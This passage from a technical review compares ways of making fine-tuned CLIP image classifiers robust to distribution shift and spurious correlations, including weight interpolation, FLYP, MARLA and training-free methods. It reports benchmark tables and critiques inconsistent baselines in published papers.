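At α = 0.5, the mixture beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model in every column. It is also less sensitive to the training settings. With ordinary fine-tuning, models trained at two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted datasets, a gap that could not be seen from the ImageNet results.

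*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) changes the training instead. Its method, FLYP, uses CLIP's own contrastive loss, as Yang and colleagues did on Waterbirds, but updates all the weights of both encoders rather than only the projection layers. The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. For the mixtures, Goyal and colleagues chose the α with the highest accuracy on ImageNet validation images.

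| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, interpolated | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% |
| FLYP, interpolated | 82.9% | 63.2% |

Without interpolation, FLYP achieves most of the gain that interpolation brings to ordinary fine-tuning, and interpolating its weights helps further. Its contrastive loss and its training of the text encoder both contribute. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy lowered the score by 2 points on familiar cameras and 0.6 on new ones. Freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively.

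The contrastive loss may have done so well on Waterbirds because images of the same class compete for their shared prompt. When Goyal and colleagues removed this competition in a two-class task, detecting tumour tissue, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. This fits the explanation, but they measured average accuracy and did not divide the images into groups.

A higher mean accuracy over shifted datasets is weak evidence that the worst group improved. The first table in this subsection illustrates this if we treat each dataset as a group. An α of 0.7 gives the best ImageNet accuracy and a mean 2.5 points above zero-shot, but the mixture is 2.4 points below zero-shot on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Accuracy on each dataset is also an average over all its images. If 5% of them belong to a group whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the dataset's accuracy drops by only two points, and a gain of just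 over two points on the other images would offset the drop.

### Worst-region accuracy on satellite images

The closest these two studies come to testing whole-network interpolation on groups is FMoW-WILDS, where they report accuracy in the worst of the world regions. They fine-tuned on older satellite images and tested on later ones. Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation helped:

| Model | Accuracy, training period | Worst region, later period |
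|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 28.0% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 73.0% | 49.5% |
| Interpolated, best α for each column | 74.8% | 49.7% |

The 3.5-point gain at α = 0.5 is the fairer result, because α in the last row was chosen using the test results. Mixing in the weaker model helped even though it had about half the accuracy. With 62 classes, some of the gain could come from images that both models get wrong in different ways.

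Goyal and colleagues did not reproduce this gain. They used the smaller ViT-B/16 and chose α by accuracy on validation images from the training distribution. Interpolation then gave no improvement on FMoW-WILDS for any of the methods they compared with FLYP. Their results without it were:

| Method | Accuracy, training distribution | Worst region, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.4% | 18.7% |
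| Linear probe | 48.2% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 68.5% | 39.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 68.4% | 40.4% |
| FLYP | 68.6% | 41.3% |

Their rule for choosing α may explain part of the disagreement, because it maximizes average accuracy without considering accuracy by region. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments a mixture also raised accuracy in the training period, to 74.8%, so the same rule would have selected a mixture there too. The encoders and training settings also differed. The two studies disagree on iWildCam as well. In one, an equal mixture raised the score on new cameras from 39.9 to 46.1, while in the other, the chosen α gave the same score as the fine-tuned model, 35.0.

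In the worst region, FLYP's two-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning is larger than the variation between runs, but its 0.9-point lead over fine-tuning from a probe is not. Fine-tuning had a larger lead, almost nine points, over the linear probe, which leaves the encoder frozen. This supports the suspicion that CLIP's frozen embeddings lack some of the information needed for satellite images.

These regional results don't show what interpolation would do on Waterbirds or CelebA, because a region doesn't suggest one particular wrong class. Zero-shot CLIP is also so inaccurate on satellite images that fine-tuning can't make it much worse. The risk is greater on data like CelebA, where the zero-shot model starts out accurate on the group that training harms.

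### Looking for the worst subpopulation

The worst region is only the worst of a few predefined groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead look for the subpopulation with the highest average loss among all that make up at least a given share of the data. They train a model to predict the loss on an image from its metadata, such as location, year and cloud cover. They then average the loss over the part of the data where the predicted loss is highest, correcting for errors in the prediction.

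Suppose the metadata divide the images into five equal parts with average losses of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. The overall average is 3, but the worst subpopulation with at least 40% of the data has an average loss of 5.5, and the worst with at least 20% has an average of 8.

They applied this to four FMoW-WILDS models that had similar accuracy on images from the training period. One was a CLIP model interpolated with WiSE-FT, and the other three were networks pretrained on ImageNet.

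| Model | Average loss, training period | Accuracy, later period | Accuracy in Africa, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant risk minimisation | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

Someone choosing by average loss would have picked the third model, which ties for the lowest accuracy in Africa. If they had instead used worst-subpopulation loss, measured only on images from the training period, they would have picked the CLIP model, which performed best on the later images.

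This comparison supports the measure more than it supports interpolation. The CLIP model differs from the others in its architecture and pretraining data, and Li and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned CLIP model without interpolation. The five-point lead in Africa could therefore come entirely from CLIP's pretraining. The measure could still help choose α if the metadata describe whatever makes a group difficult. For Waterbirds, the metadata would have to include the background, which together with the class amounts to a group label.

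## What each method needs in group labels, access and compute

Most methods for CLIP don't use group labels in the training set, but few avoid them entirely. The table lists what each method needs. Parameter counts are for two classes and CLIP's ResNet-50 unless otherwise noted in the cell. Blank cells mean no value was reported.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Access needed | Parameters trained | Reported training cost |
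|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, tuned prompt | None | Prompt | Embeddings | 0 | None |
| Linear probe | None | Settings, stopping point | Embeddings | 2,048 | 157 s (Waterbirds), 2,437 s (CelebA) |
| WiSE-FT on a probe | None | α | Embeddings | 2,048 | |
| DFR, true groups | Every image it samples | Often the same images | Embeddings | 2,048 | |
| DFR, inferred groups | None | Settings, stopping point, clustering | Embeddings | 2,048 | |
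| Contrastive adapter | None | Settings, stopping point, clustering | Embeddings | 263,424 | About 30 min (Waterbirds, one P100) |
| PPA | None | τ, stopping point | Embeddings | 4,096 | 100 epochs on one A6000 |
| FairerCLIP | None | Settings | Embeddings | 3,000 (Waterbirds), 8,000 (CelebA), image side | 32 s (Waterbirds), 222 s (CelebA) |
| CoOp | None | Stopping point, in PPA's tests | Text-encoder gradients | 3,072 | |
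| Debiased Prompt Tuning | None | None | Text-encoder gradients | 3,072 | |
| Controllable Prompt Tuning | Every image | Stopping point | Text-encoder gradients | 8,192 | |
| CFR | None | Stopping point | Image encoder's last layer | About 786,000 (ViT-L/14@336px) | |
| Group DRO on the last layer | Every image | Stopping point | Image encoder's last layer | 14.8 million | |
| Full fine-tuning (FLYP) | None | None | All weights | All | |

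The times come from different machines, so only the FairerCLIP and linear-probe times are directly comparable. The half hour for training the contrastive adapter on precomputed embeddings excludes the time needed to compute them.

### What the validation labels decide

A claim that a method needs no group labels usually refers only to the training set. For a contrastive adapter, Zhang and Ré tried three learning rates, three weight decays and two sources of initial predictions, which gives 18 combinations before counting the options for positives and negatives. With up to 100 stopping points each, the group labels in the validation set could be used to choose among as many as 1,800 classifiers. For PPA, five values of τ and 100 epochs give 500 classifiers to choose from.

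These labels are a substantial resource, since anyone who has them could also train on them, as DFR does.

When group labels are unavailable, worst-class accuracy is a common substitute for worst-group accuracy. How well it works depends on the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 50% on both classes and is easy to detect. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, the same classifier would score about 95% on both.

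CelebA is closer to the second case. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of blond women and 10% of blond men. If men make up 5.7% of blond people, as in the training set, its accuracy on the blond class is still 90%.

### What happens without them

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested methods under three levels of knowledge about the groups. With no knowledge, they chose settings by worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, they chose settings by accuracy on the worst group among those defined by one known attribute, but tested on all groups. With complete knowledge, they chose settings by accuracy on the worst of all groups.

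They also proposed a method of their own, MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation). It starts from a network trained by ERM and holds out a fifth of the training data. It weights the held-out examples as AFR does, but without the correction for class size. MARLA then finds the k directions in which the reweighted features vary most and puts them in a matrix V. For an input with features z, it changes the class scores to

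new scores = old scores + AᵀVᵀz

and trains only the matrix A, which has one row per direction and one column per class. With ten directions and two classes, that is 20 parameters. The restriction seems to matter. On Waterbirds, with no group knowledge, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% for MARLA and 82.0% for a version that could change the whole last layer.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with no knowledge and with complete knowledge. GRACE is a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and its groups depend on age and sex.

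| Dataset | Method | No groups known | All groups known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | MARLA | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | ERM | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | JTT | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | MARLA | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| GRACE | ERM | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| GRACE | JTT | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| GRACE | AFR | 52.7% | 87.6% |
| GRACE | MARLA | 94.2% | 95.0% |

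Without validation group labels, JTT lost 16 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA, where it fell below ERM. Some of this drop may not come from the missing labels, because the figures with all groups known are from JTT's original paper and the others are from new runs. The GRACE comparison is cleaner, since Gourabathina and colleagues ran the methods in both settings. There, JTT lost 23 points and AFR lost 35. Both did worse than ERM even with the labels, so the labels mainly kept them from falling much further below it.

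Several other methods scored three or four points higher on GRACE without group knowledge than with it, which suggests that differences of this size are noise.

The partial-knowledge results on GRACE are harder to believe. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, had a worst-group accuracy of 92.3% with no group knowledge, 52.3% when age was known and 88.3% with complete knowledge. Its average accuracy with age known was 77.1%, so at least one age group had an accuracy at or below that level. Selecting models by their accuracy on the worst age group should therefore have favoured the no-knowledge model, which had an accuracy of at least 92.3% on every group. Something besides the labels probably differed between the runs.

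MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets with no knowledge and in six of nine partial-knowledge settings. With complete knowledge, other methods beat it by up to four points on CelebA. The main image tests used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, not CLIP. MARLA needs only features and class scores, so it could run on CLIP embeddings, but these tests don't show how well it would work with them.

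### Groups missing from the list

Group labels can also be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues consider the case where Group DRO omits one group and minimises the highest loss over the rest. They prove that, for at least one choice of the omitted group, either ERM already minimises that loss, or some solution that minimises it has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

Leaving a group off the list can therefore harm it, though the theorem allows for cases where no omitted group is harmed. The theorem applies to exact solutions on the whole population, not to networks trained on a sample.

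The reason is that ERM minimises a weighted average of the group losses, so any solution with different group losses must be worse than ERM on at least one group. Take three groups of equal size and two classifiers:

| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

ERM picks A. Group DRO with all three groups also picks A, because A's highest group loss is 0.4 and B's is 0.5. If group 3 is missing from the list, Group DRO picks B, and the loss on group 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

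Gourabathina and colleagues found that Group DRO was 6 to 40 points less accurate than ERM on an unlisted group in simulated data. They built the data so that the misleading features worked in opposite directions for the listed and unlisted groups, and the size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over to real images. But the same conflict could arise with CLIP on UrbanCars if someone labels only the backgrounds.

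### One pass through the encoder or many

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to compute, which depends mainly on how often training has to run an encoder.

CelebA's training set has 162,770 images. Computing their embeddings takes one pass per image through the image encoder, and storing them takes about 500 megabytes for ViT-L/14 at four bytes per number. Training on the stored embeddings for 100 epochs needs no further passes through the encoder.

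Full fine-tuning for 100 epochs takes 16.3 million forward passes, each followed by a backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the total equals 48.8 million forward passes, or 300 times the compute needed to produce the stored embeddings. If a GPU runs 500 forward passes per second, the embeddings take five and a half minutes and fine-tuning takes 27 hours. Fine-tuning for 10 epochs would reduce the ratio to 30.

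Hyperparameter tuning widens the gap in compute time between fine-tuning and training probes or adapters on embeddings. Trying three learning rates and three weight decays would raise the fine-tuning time to about ten days, while the embeddings would still take five and a half minutes because they are computed only once. Training the probe or adapter adds time to each run, but much less than training an image encoder would.

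Training on stored embeddings rules out random cropping and similar changes to the images, unless one also embeds and stores the changed versions. Using ten crops per image would require ten times as many passes through the image encoder.

With two classes, prompt learning takes relatively little compute, even though it needs gradients through the text encoder. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* uses a batch size of 512 for CelebA, at which 100 epochs take 31,800 steps. With one prompt per class, those steps need 63,600 forward passes through the text encoder and as many backward passes, equivalent to about 191,000 forward passes. This is close to the number of image passes needed to compute the embeddings. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same number of steps would need 500 times as many text passes.

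Methods that train only the encoder's last layer fall in between. The earlier layers are frozen, so their output can also be stored. For ViT-L/14, that output is only 1,024 numbers per image. For CLIP's ResNet-50, it is a grid of 49 positions with 2,048 numbers each, or about 65 gigabytes for CelebA.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* also tested what the additional access buys. It applied the same inferred groups and size correction to several ways of training CLIP's ResNet-50, with these worst-group accuracies:

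| What PPA trains | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Two-layer network on the embeddings | 83.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| Adapters for images and text | 78.2% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Prompts | 83.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| All weights | 83.7% | 91.8% | 89.5% |

Full fine-tuning did no better than the linear probe on worst-group accuracy. Its small lead on CelebA amounts to classifying about one more of the 180 blond men correctly. Its average accuracy was one or two points higher on Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper gives one learning rate for all its experiments, which may not suit full fine-tuning. The result may also not hold for data like the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, where full fine-tuning clearly beat a probe.

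### Methods without training

Training-free methods need no group labels and do not optimise a classifier. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) changes the test image instead. It uses an object detector and a segmentation model to find the part that defines the class, such as the bird or the hair. It then alters the rest of the image until it is equally similar to every class embedding, puts the original part back and classifies the result with zero-shot CLIP.

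With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. These results are 15 and 3 points below the original contrastive-adapter results for the same encoder, respectively. With the smaller ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy reached only 36.4% on Waterbirds, and average accuracy fell by five points.

The user has to name the feature that matters but not the spurious attribute. The method needs less training but more computation for each test image. Altering the background takes just under 70 milliseconds on average on an A100 GPU. The method also needs the segmentation models and, apparently, gradients through CLIP's image encoder, neither of which a linear probe needs.

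When class labels are available, a less demanding option is to compute the mean embedding of each class and assign each test image to the class whose mean is most similar. In *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) used this method with CLIP's ViT-L/14 and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.8% to 85.7% on Waterbirds and from 69.2% to 86.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy also rose, by 10 and 13 points respectively. The method needs one pass through the encoder and no group labels.

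Vaish and colleagues credit this to separating the object from its attributes, but averaging doesn't guarantee that separation. If 95% of waterbirds have water behind them, their mean embedding also reflects the water. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for the bird (±1) and one for the background (±2). With the Waterbirds proportions, the class means are (1, 1.8) and (−1, −1.8), and a waterbird on land at (1, −2) is closer to the landbird mean. How well the method works should therefore depend on the group proportions among the averaged images and on how strongly the embedding encodes the background.

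### Why the published figures do not form a ranking

Papers often report worst-group accuracies for different encoders, prompts, data splits and selection rules. Zero-shot baselines can differ by tens of points even for the same encoder and dataset. Papers can also use different data under the same benchmark name. *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, for example, moved 5% of BAR's test images into the training set, so its BAR results aren't comparable with those on the original split.

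Copied baselines make these differences hard to see. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports the same ResNet-50 results as Zhang and Ré, to the decimal, for the linear probe, WiSE-FT and contrastive adapters on Waterbirds and CelebA, but its zero-shot results differ. WiSE-FT therefore appears to score below zero-shot classification on Waterbirds (49.8% against 54.2%), although the 49.8% was probably a zero-shot result itself. On CelebA, WiSE-FT appears to gain 31 points over zero-shot, compared with 12 in Zhang and Ré's results.

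The copied probe result also inflates the apparent benefit of PPA. The PPA paper's component analysis starts from the probe's 7.9% on Waterbirds and ends at 84.3%. But in the same paper, ordinary training gave 57% to 67% for prompts and adapters on ResNet-50 and for probes on three other encoders. A ResNet-50 probe with ordinary training would probably have scored about 60%, which would make the gain from PPA about 25 points instead of 76.

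Two other sets of results in the same paper have labels that don't match their apparent sources. The Living-17 results for JTT are identical, with both encoders, to Zhang and Ré's results for upsampled DFR. The two methods are similar, but these results are not a separate test of JTT. The Group DRO and CFR results labelled "ViT-L/14" are the ones You and colleagues obtained with ViT-L/14@336px.

Wu and Cai likewise combine results from Zhang and Ré with results that match those in the FairerCLIP paper. The Waterbirds averages from Zhang and Ré appear to be reweighted to the training proportions, while the FairerCLIP ones look like plain test averages. The column for the gap between average and worst-group accuracy therefore mixes two measures.
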